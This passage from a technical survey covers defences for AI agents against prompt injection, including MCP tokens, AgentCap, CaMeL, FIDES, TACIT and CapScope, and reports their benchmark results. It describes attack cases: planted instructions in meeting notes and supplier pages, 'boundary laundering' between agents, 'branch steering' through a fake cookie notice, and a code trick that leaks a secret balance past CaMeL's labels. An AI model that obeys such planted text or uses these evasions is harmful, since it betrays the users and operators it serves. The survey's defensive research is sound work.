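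The rules are less cautious when a token's scopes turn out to be too narrow. If a call needs more than the token allows, the server replies with the missing scopes, and the client should ask for a new token with those scopes plus all the ones it requested before. This saves the user from repeated consent screens, but an agent that needed `files:write` once may still have it when it reads a hostile page hours later. With separate capabilities, the program could discard write access as soon as it finished writing.

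The OAuth rules don't apply to tools that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output. The software should instead take credentials "from the environment". In practice, this often means using whatever keys are available to the user's account, which is close to ambient authority.

In *MCP's Auth Hardening*, the security vendor Tigera approves of the July changes but points out that they concern how a client authenticates to a server. The rules still don't cover the agent's identity, the authorization of individual requests or delegation between agents. Tigera has an interest in saying this, but the text of the rules supports it.

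### Theft, revocation and chains of agents

MCP's tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. If a thief finds one in a log file, the thief's requests look legitimate, so the MCP specification recommends tokens that expire quickly. Restricting a token to one server limits where a thief can use it, but the thief can still use it at that server. UCAN's signed requests address this problem, as do optional extensions to OAuth.

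Binding a token to its holder gives little protection against the other adversaries in the valve purchase. The owner of a rented server can copy the agent's private key along with the token, unless the company has split the key among several machines. An agent that follows a hidden instruction will sign the bad request itself.

The main attraction of public-key tokens is that a verifier can check them without contacting anyone, but this makes them hard to revoke. A signature proves that someone granted a power, but not whether they have since withdrawn it. If the haulier accepts ten-minute tokens offline and the company cancels one after a minute, the holder can keep booking slots for nine more minutes. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but requires more frequent renewals, and a list of cancelled tokens eliminates it only if the haulier fetches the list before each booking. Spending limits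 raise the same problem, because two verifiers that don't communicate can each let the holder spend the same last 200 euros.

| Credential | What the verifier needs | Who can narrow it | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCapN live reference | Its own table for the connection | Any holder, by sharing a forwarder | Nothing on another connection |
| Macaroon | The issuer's secret key | Any holder | Use it until it expires |
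| Biscuit | The issuer's public key | Any holder | Use it until it expires |
| UCAN | The resource owner's public key and the chain | Any holder whose grant allows delegation | Nothing without the holder's private key |
| OAuth token under MCP | The authorization server's key, or an answer from that server | The authorization server | Use it at one server until it expires |

Delegation between agents adds the problem of tracking who did what. The purchasing agent may delegate price comparison to a helper, which delegates the fetching of quality certificates to another. When a macaroon comes back from the end of such a chain, the payment service can see every condition but not who added it. A UCAN chain includes each delegator's public key, so the auditor could identify the delegators months later if someone had recorded who held each key.

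Under MCP, the chain ends at each tool server because the server may not forward the client's token. The service behind it receives only the server's own token, which doesn't carry the client's limits. The ban prevents a token from working at services it wasn't intended for, but the tool server now uses its own single set of powers on behalf of many clients, much like the Tymshare compiler. To prevent one version of the resulting confused-deputy attack, the security rules require a server that uses a single fixed identity with an outside service to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client. Otherwise, an attacker could exploit an earlier approval.

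### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds the missing checks on individual calls by placing a wrapper between the agent and its MCP tools. The wrapper requests permission from a policy engine for each call the model proposes. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed token for that action, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

The engine applies seven tests. The agent must not be in quarantine, the tool must be in the catalogue, and the purpose the model declares must be on a list for that tool. The agent's trust score must be high enough, and it must already hold any tokens the policy requires. The new token must not create a forbidden combination with others, such as access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. Any argument the policy marks as sensitive must be supported by a trusted source.

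A sample banking policy illustrates the last of these. A token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, allows one call, and requires the agent to have permission to read the balance first. It also marks the recipient as sensitive. The engine refuses a payment if the account number appears only in hidden text on a supplier's page, but the payment can go ahead if the number also appears in the owner's instructions. Mellafe Zuvic found this check on values missing from common agent frameworks. The check would also block payment to a genuine supplier whose account number appears only on its own web page.

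The declared purpose is a much weaker test. The model supplies it, so an attacker who fools the model can get it to declare a false purpose, such as paying a bill. Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the declaration only to tie a token to one of the purposes the policy allows.

AgentCap binds each token to one agent and one session. An agent can pass a token to a subordinate under these rules, where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, and the marked letters belong to the subordinate's token:

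> a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

With d = 3, the subordinate can have at most d = 2, the next agent 1 and the next 0, so every chain ends. The gateway checks each link from the last agent back to the policy engine, including whether anyone has revoked it. If another agent receives a copy of the token in a message, the gateway rejects the token unless that agent belongs to the same chain and session.

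The resource must stay the same at every step, so an agent with access to a whole supplier ledger cannot delegate access to just one record, as it could with a macaroon or an ordinary object. The inequality for calls applies to each subordinate separately, so under this rule alone, an agent allowed five calls could give three subordinates five each. To keep the total at five, the gateway must count all their calls together.

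The tokens carry public-key signatures, so anyone can check their contents offline. Only the gateway's records show whether a token has calls left or has been revoked. Those records also have to track sessions, since the Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

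| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with | Drop in completion without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

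Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to produce a misleading text answer, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or supplied a value through a field that the policy had not labelled as untrusted. In separate scripted scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand the authority of delegated tokens or reuse them in unrelated sessions. The median time was 67 microseconds to issue a token, 80 to verify one, and 151 for a chain of three delegations.

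These are strong results for a fixed set of attacks. Suresh and Gao ran each setting once, so small differences in the table may be noise. They wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks before running the tests, and did not tune the policies to the results. But a company rarely knows in advance everything its staff will ask an agent to do, and a policy will block tasks its writer did not anticipate. The attacks came from the benchmarks, and zero successes against them is weaker evidence than zero successes by an attacker who has read the policy and is looking for an unmarked argument.

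The trust score may give such an attacker another opening. An agent starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7. After three refusals in a row the score is 0.274, and AgentCap quarantines the agent. A hostile page that cannot steal money might still provoke three refused calls and shut the purchasing agent down. Even one refusal lowers the score to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for sending money. Each normal result then raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again.

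AgentCap also assumes that one organisation runs the policy engine, the gateway and all the agents. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents and servers to future work, so their system could govern the purchasing agent and its helpers but not a token the manufacturer gives to the supplier's agent.

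## Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent: CaMeL

An agent that has to send mail needs a capability to send it, and anyone who can influence the agent's model can then influence what it sends. Suppose the purchasing agent holds a capability to write to only one supplier. That supplier's page contains a hidden instruction for buyers to attach the quotes they have received from competitors, and the agent follows it. The mail goes to a permitted address through a legitimate reference. A tighter capability would reduce the damage, as the 200-euro purse does, but the agent's job is to read what suppliers write and reply. The object-capability model controls references, not plain data, so it cannot let the agent read the competitors' quotes while preventing it from sending them to this supplier.

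AgentCap covers part of this gap by checking whether a sensitive value, such as an account number, also appears in a trusted source. CaMeL goes further by fixing the agent's possible actions before any model reads untrusted text, then tracking every value that comes from that text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published this Google DeepMind design in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

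### A program written before the reading starts

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern uses one language model that can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and a second that receives the untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the model with the tools writes a complete program.

The paper's example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes, which other people can edit. A simplified program for this request would be:

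```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = read_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL produces and runs such a program:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the notes.
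2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes in a variable.
3. For each `ask`, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer has to fit a form that the program specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value. The label records where the value came from (its "Sources") and who may read it (its "Readers"). `address` gets its value from the notes, so its label lists them as a source.
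5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it.

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to email every file in the folder to mallory@example.com. This may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the program contains only one call to `send_email`. The attack fails because the planning model wrote the program without reading the notes.

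The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with Mallory's. The program then runs as written, but with the wrong value in `address`, and only the policy can stop it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a suitable policy, which blocks sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it. If only the user and Bob may read the document, the interpreter does not send it to Mallory.

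A third option is to change the document's name so that the program fetches the salary list. The same policy blocks this unless Bob is allowed to see salaries, in which case he gets the wrong document.

A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from the user or the company's address book. That would stop the switch to Mallory even for a public document, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's address is only in the notes. AgentCap's check on sensitive values has the same drawback.

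### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its "capabilities" are data-flow labels that record where a value came from and who may receive it. Unlike an object capability, a label grants no power, and a program that holds the value `address` can do only what the interpreter allows with it. The Readers part of the label is closer to an access-control list that stays attached to every copy of the data. The theory behind such labels, information-flow control, goes back to Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s.

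David C's rule left open what the purchasing agent may use from a supplier's page when it pays. With labels, a policy can accept a price from the page but refuse an account number, though someone has to write that policy for every tool.

The two methods can also be combined. The interpreter could hold a purse instead of the company's payment login, so a mistake in the policy would cost at most 200 euros.

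### AgentDojo and the cost in finished tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, in four simulated settings. Each attack hides an instruction in data that the agent's tools return. The benchmark then checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The original version combined tasks and attacks into 629 cases. Attacks later added to the office setting raised the total to 949, the number Suresh and Gao used.

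*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with eliminating nearly all the attacks while keeping "comparable task performance". Later reruns confirm the security but show a much larger loss in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system, SecureClaw, finished 59. The test connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

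In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, but the two reruns had results in the same direction.

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks partly because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it, so the model needs an exact description of the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using several CaMeL agents that worked together without policies. Compared with undefended agents, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

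Policies account for the rest of the loss in usefulness, and better models are less likely to reduce that part. A policy that blocks any address taken from meeting notes does so no matter which model wrote the program.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, with GPT-4o as the model. (Tokens are the units of text that models process and that vendors charge for.)

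Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking cases behind the security figures by what an attack would need, and only 47 of them test the labels and policies. In the other 97, the attack requires a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so planning before reading untrusted text is generally enough to defeat it.

The newest models also resist the benchmark's attacks more easily. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no defence, resisted all 949 attacks in a version of the benchmark adapted for several agents. They warn against reading this as general immunity, since attacks succeeded against every model tested in the Gray Swan contest. For the same reason, the absence of successful attacks on CaMeL in AgentDojo is weaker evidence of its security than its structure, which prevents the planning model from obeying untrusted text, whoever wrote it, by never passing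 that text to the model.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), uses similar labels but does not require a complete program in advance. It keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call, receives the result and chooses the next.

FIDES labels the conversation. One part of the label records whether everything in the conversation so far is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Data combined from two sources keeps the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file, and Bob, Carl and Dora may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a text based on both. A single untrusted email therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks any consequential action, such as a payment.

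To prevent this, FIDES checks each result before adding it to the conversation. If any part would make the label stricter, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model process it. The main model still sees trusted results directly and can change its plan in response, which CaMeL's planning model cannot do.

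FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns "yes", and the planning model reads that one word and continues. A hostile email can cause a false "yes", but it cannot pass an instruction to the planning model through a one-bit answer.

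Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack. The "basic" agent is an ordinary one, and "checks" means the labels and policies were in force. The task counts come from Peters-Gill and colleagues.

| Setting | Tasks | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
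|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 44% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 43% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the basic agent's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered some of the loss, reaching 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES scored 16 points higher than the basic agent with checks. FIDES did worse in the travel setting, where the policies let most tools run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

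Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. None succeeded with checks, after Costa and colleagues set aside a few cases that they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. But AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company would have to label its data without knowing which attacks were coming. The tests also left out the yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how well that feature works.

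### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) places CaMeL among six ways to build a safer agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
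| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Change the values that the reading model returns |
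| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

Context minimisation addresses a different danger, hostile text in the user's own prompt. An honest user can unknowingly introduce such text by pasting something from a web page, and CaMeL would treat the pasted text as trusted.

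A simpler pattern is sometimes enough. To find out which of a dozen suppliers offer a certain valve, the purchasing agent could use map-reduce, with a separate, isolated model reading each website. A dishonest supplier could lie about its own stock but couldn't affect the answers for the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, and they recommend agents that can do less.

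### Attacks that change only the text

All the patterns that let a model process untrusted text allow that text to affect what the model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can rewrite the message, though it cannot add a recipient. A supplier could also claim on its page a certificate that its valves don't have, and the purchasing agent would repeat the claim in its report. Costa and colleagues point out that a policy could also require a message's content to be trusted, but then the agent could not send a summary of anything a stranger had written.

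A harder case arises when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one AgentDojo task, the agent makes a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker has replaced. The benchmark counted two injections as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation, and according to Garby and colleagues, one was of this kind. The CaMeL paper excludes such attacks from the threats it addresses. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

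Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, to make such decisions explicit. Its planning model can mark a value as trusted by writing an "endorse" instruction, but must do so before seeing the data. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved a replaced payment file. Without "endorse", Randori blocked that attack too, but could no longer carry out legitimate requests to act on a file.

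### Leaks that the labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL blocks the obvious version, in which a program sends an email only if an account balance is above some threshold. An old trick from the 1970s gets around this:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips `rich = False`. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when an assignment runs, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the recipient learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

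An attacker who controls only the meeting notes cannot write this program, because the planning model writes it. The flaw matters more if hostile text gets into the user's request or if the planning model happens to write a similar program.

The other leak they describe comes from CaMeL retrying after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and six well-chosen attempts would be enough to determine a whole number from 0 to 63. Garby and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that their own language, LLMbda, doesn't have the label-tracking flaw. The extended version of CaMeL by Peters-Gill and colleagues removes the retries but still has that flaw.

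FIDES does not try to stop leaks of this kind. Its guarantee covers only direct copying of data, not timing or what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. If the purchasing agent asks for a second quote only when the first is above 42 euros, the supplier learns something from the second request. Stricter labels would not solve this for a negotiation, because every counter-offer depends on the secret limit. A policy that kept all trace of the limit from the supplier would also block the counter-offers.

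### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to read something before it can know which steps to take. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks their CaMeL agents failed were of this type. In other cases, a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program, written in advance, continued as normal. AgentDojo may understate the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which agents have to adapt their plans and some third-party instructions are helpful.

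A planning model that tries to prepare for every possible instruction may undo the protection. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that asked it to follow the instructions in a file precisely, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool. Text in the file could then trigger any of those tools, and two attacks succeeded.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) deliberately used large branching plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

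More branches in the program give an attacker more paths to choose from. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. It is hard to write a policy against this because "click at this point", unlike "pay this account", has no fixed meaning. The agent can compare the screenshot with the page's code or ask another model to confirm, but these checks can also be fooled.

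### Untrusted text that passes between agents

CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, all without policies: a coordinator, an agent that read a database, and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database entry contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

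The coordinator's program correctly handled the summary as untrusted data. But it then put the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

Their remedy splits each request into a plain instruction and a set of variables that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the variables. In tests with five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and none with the new protocol. On AssetOpsBench, the protocol lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

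The protocol covers agents arranged in a tree, where each takes orders from one parent and all run on interpreters that respect the labels. The manufacturer can set this up for its own helpers. But if it sends a labelled value to the supplier's agent, the label is then data on the supplier's machine, and the supplier can delete it.

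## Capability-safe languages for code that agents write

CaMeL's planning model acts by writing a program, and many other agents now do the same. The model writes a few lines of code that call several tools, loop over the results and return only the answer. This uses fewer tokens than making one tool call at a time and makes the agent's actions easier to audit. But most programming languages have ambient authority built in. Any Python program can open a file by name or connect to a server, so code that an agent wrote to compare valve prices could also read the company's mail and post it on a website.

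CaMeL's restricted Python avoids this, but it doesn't let the model define functions. The alternative is a full programming language in which code can use only what it receives.

### What the language has to guarantee

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, list three requirements for a language in which untrusted agents write code:

- *Capability safety*: a program cannot forge a capability or conceal that it needs one.
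- *Capability completeness*: every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, except those that the system can contain while the program runs. A single leftover function that opens any file by name would defeat the whole scheme.
- *Local purity*: the language can express that a piece of code uses no capabilities, or only certain ones.

Older object-capability languages such as E enforce their rules at run time and cannot express local purity. Purity helps when an agent has to both read competitors' quotes and write to a supplier, a problem that capabilities alone could not solve. A function without capabilities can process the quotes but cannot send them anywhere.

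### Capture checking

Scala 3 is a general-purpose language whose compiler checks the type of every value before a program runs. A type normally describes only a value's form, for example text, a number, or a function from text to numbers. An experimental feature called capture checking adds a "capture set", which lists the capabilities the value may use:

- `String -> Int` is a function from text to a number that uses no capabilities.
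- `String ->{reply} Int` is the same kind of function, but it may use the capability `reply`.
- `String => Int` may use any capability.

Odersky and colleagues put secret data in a sealed container, `Classified`. A program can work on the contents only by passing a function to the container's `map` method, which accepts only functions without capabilities and seals the result again. Here is a simplified version for the valve purchase:

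```
val quotes: Classified[String] = readClassified("secret/quotes.txt")
val reply = access("outbox/supplier.txt")

quotes.map { text => lowestPrice(text) }    // accepted
quotes.map { text => reply.write(text) }    // rejected
```

The function that finds the lowest price has the type `String -> Int`, so the compiler accepts it, and the result is a sealed number. The function that writes the quotes into the supplier's reply has the type `String ->{reply} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The compiler reports that the capability `reply` "cannot flow into capture set {}", so the program never starts.

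This also stops the secret-balance trick that got past CaMeL's labels, because the function given to `map` isn't allowed to change variables outside itself, and the program can't compare a sealed balance with a threshold anywhere else.

Capture checking can also limit how long a program keeps a capability. Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, opens a directory for one block of code. The block may return text it has read, but the compiler rejects a block that returns a function for reading more files later.

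### TACIT

TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. It handles each piece of code as follows:

1. The agent sends Scala code as the argument of a tool call.
2. The server compiles the code in "safe mode", which forbids features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type conversions and looking up functions by name at run time.
3. If the compiler finds an error, the server returns the message to the agent, which can try again. None of the code has run.
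4. If the code compiles, the server runs it. A library checks details that the types don't cover, such as whether a file is inside the permitted directory.
5. The server returns the output to the agent. Sealed values appear there as `Classified(****)`, while the user's own terminal shows their contents.

The agent's model never receives the secrets, but it can write code that passes them to a separate, trusted model on the owner's machine. For instance, the trusted model can summarise a secret contract, and the summary stays sealed.

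In the valve purchase, the agent can calculate which supplier is cheapest, but the answer is sealed too, so the agent can't use it to place an order. The owner would have to read the answer and decide, or add a tool to the library that accepts a sealed value and releases a limited part of it.

### Tests of TACIT

Odersky and colleagues first tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secrets, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected instructions, and added 11 malicious requests from the user, some of which impersonated an administrator. They counted a trial as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

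With the secrets sealed, neither model leaked anything in 131 trials, and they completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks. With the secrets in plain text, injected instructions caused 3 leaks in 240 trials, all with MiniMax, and malicious user requests caused 10 leaks in 22 trials, 8 of them with MiniMax. So in this test TACIT mostly protected secrets from malicious users, since the models already resisted nearly all the injected instructions.

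Odersky and colleagues tested whether writing Scala makes agents worse at their work, using τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. At most 8% of the code needed another attempt after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

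The τ²-bench result shows that models can write typed Scala, a language much rarer in their training data than Python, but not how well they work when the compiler forbids some of the obvious solutions. The tools in that test handle no sealed data, and their published signatures include no capabilities. The function that cancels a flight, for example, takes only a reservation number.

AgentDojo is a harder test because in it TACIT seals the emails, files and web pages that the agent's tools return. The table also includes LACUNA, a later system from the same group (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, *LACUNA*, 2026). A LACUNA program contains gaps that the model fills with code when execution reaches them, and the compiler checks each new piece against the surrounding program. CaMeL's figures come from its original evaluation.

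| Tasks completed | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini | LACUNA, o4-mini | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Office | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
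| Successful attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's scores comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for Gemini, except on travel tasks, where CaMeL's score collapsed. With o4-mini, however, TACIT's completion rate was 28 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. The one attack that succeeded against TACIT was another case of an agent quoting hotel reviews word for word.

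Local purity may also have contributed little to these results. The AgentDojo agents were instructed to keep functions on sealed data free of side effects "when possible" and warned that any side effects happen immediately. This suggests that the compiler did not treat the test's mail and payment tools as capabilities. If so, the protection came mainly from hiding untrusted text from the agent's main model, as in the dual LLM pattern.

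LACUNA's results on τ²-bench are less encouraging than TACIT's. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. That gap is about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". LACUNA also changes how the agent holds a conversation, so the types may not explain the whole gap. The compiler rejected 22.4% of this model's code on retail tasks, and as much as 89% of a weaker model's code on telecom tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is partly because Scala is scarce in training data. *Quasar* (2025) addresses this problem by having models write a subset of Python, which a compiler translates into a language that separates internal computation from calls to outside tools.

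### Trust in the compiler, the library and outside programs

Checking types in advance doesn't slow the program when it runs, and compiling a typical piece of code takes less than a second, far less than the model takes to write it. But the owner has to trust the compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, and the library through which the code reaches files and the network. TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines long. Its programmers can mark a module as safe even though it uses forbidden features, and the compiler accepts the marking without checking it.

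Machine-checked proofs cover the basic theory of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that safe mode delivers the capability safety and local purity it promises. This is much weaker assurance than seL4's proofs provide. TACIT also doesn't address timing leaks. A function on sealed data could run longer when a secret has a certain value, and anyone who measures the delay would learn one bit.

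Existing tools are a larger problem for a coding agent, which constantly runs compilers, test suites and version control. Once a Scala program starts an external command, the type system cannot control what that command does. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and a sandbox around them. But `sbt` runs code from the project it builds, so an agent that is allowed to edit the project and run `sbt` can execute code that safe mode never checked.

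As Zhao and colleagues warn, types also can't stop a hijacked model from misusing a capability that its task requires.

### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript enforces capability safety without static types. Programs run in "compartments". According to the package documentation on Socket, a new compartment has no access to the outside world. It lacks even `fetch`, the usual JavaScript function for contacting a server, unless whoever creates the compartment supplies it. The system also freezes JavaScript's built-in objects. Otherwise, one program could, for example, replace the standard function for sorting lists and collect the data that other programs sort with it.

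Agoric's language guide, *hardened js*, gives the example of a counter that tracks the number of people in a room. The guard at the entrance receives only the function that adds one, and the guard at the exit receives only the function that subtracts one. Neither guard can do the other's job, and enforcing this doesn't require a compiler to analyse their code.

The Endo project, whose Familiar demonstration runs on Hardened JavaScript, applies the same approach to plugins and software libraries. A companion tool, LavaMoat, works out which powers each outside library appears to need and writes them into a policy that a person can review. Endo also provides a background program that hosts guest programs in separate processes. To get a handle to something, a guest program has to send a request, which the user answers through a channel that the guest cannot use.

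For the purchasing agent, the company could start a compartment that contains only the 200-euro purse. It could also put the competitors' quotes in a compartment without any references and have the code there find the lowest price. But the result comes back as ordinary data, and code that holds both the quotes and a mail capability can send the quotes. Hardened JavaScript has no rule like the one that makes TACIT's compiler reject such a program.

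Errors also appear later. If the third line of a program calls a function its compartment lacks, the first two lines have already run, and one of them may have placed an order. Zhao and colleagues give the example of code that subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the caller expects a number. LACUNA rejects the code as a whole, so the balance doesn't change. (Neither approach can undo a payment if the network fails halfway through a program.)

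### Separate permissions for each coding agent

Most coding agents work in ordinary languages and run ordinary shell commands. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, a system that applies capability-style limits to such agents from outside. They state that it is not an object-capability system. The model still names files and commands as text, and the software around it checks whether that particular agent has permission.

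In the CapScope paper's example, a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. One agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has planted a test that prints an official-looking message asking for a new signing key, which the attacker knows, in `src/auth/keys.py`. The file name looks ordinary, and the repair requires changes to files in `src`, so a policy for the whole task would allow the edit. CapScope blocks it because the runner has no permission to write.

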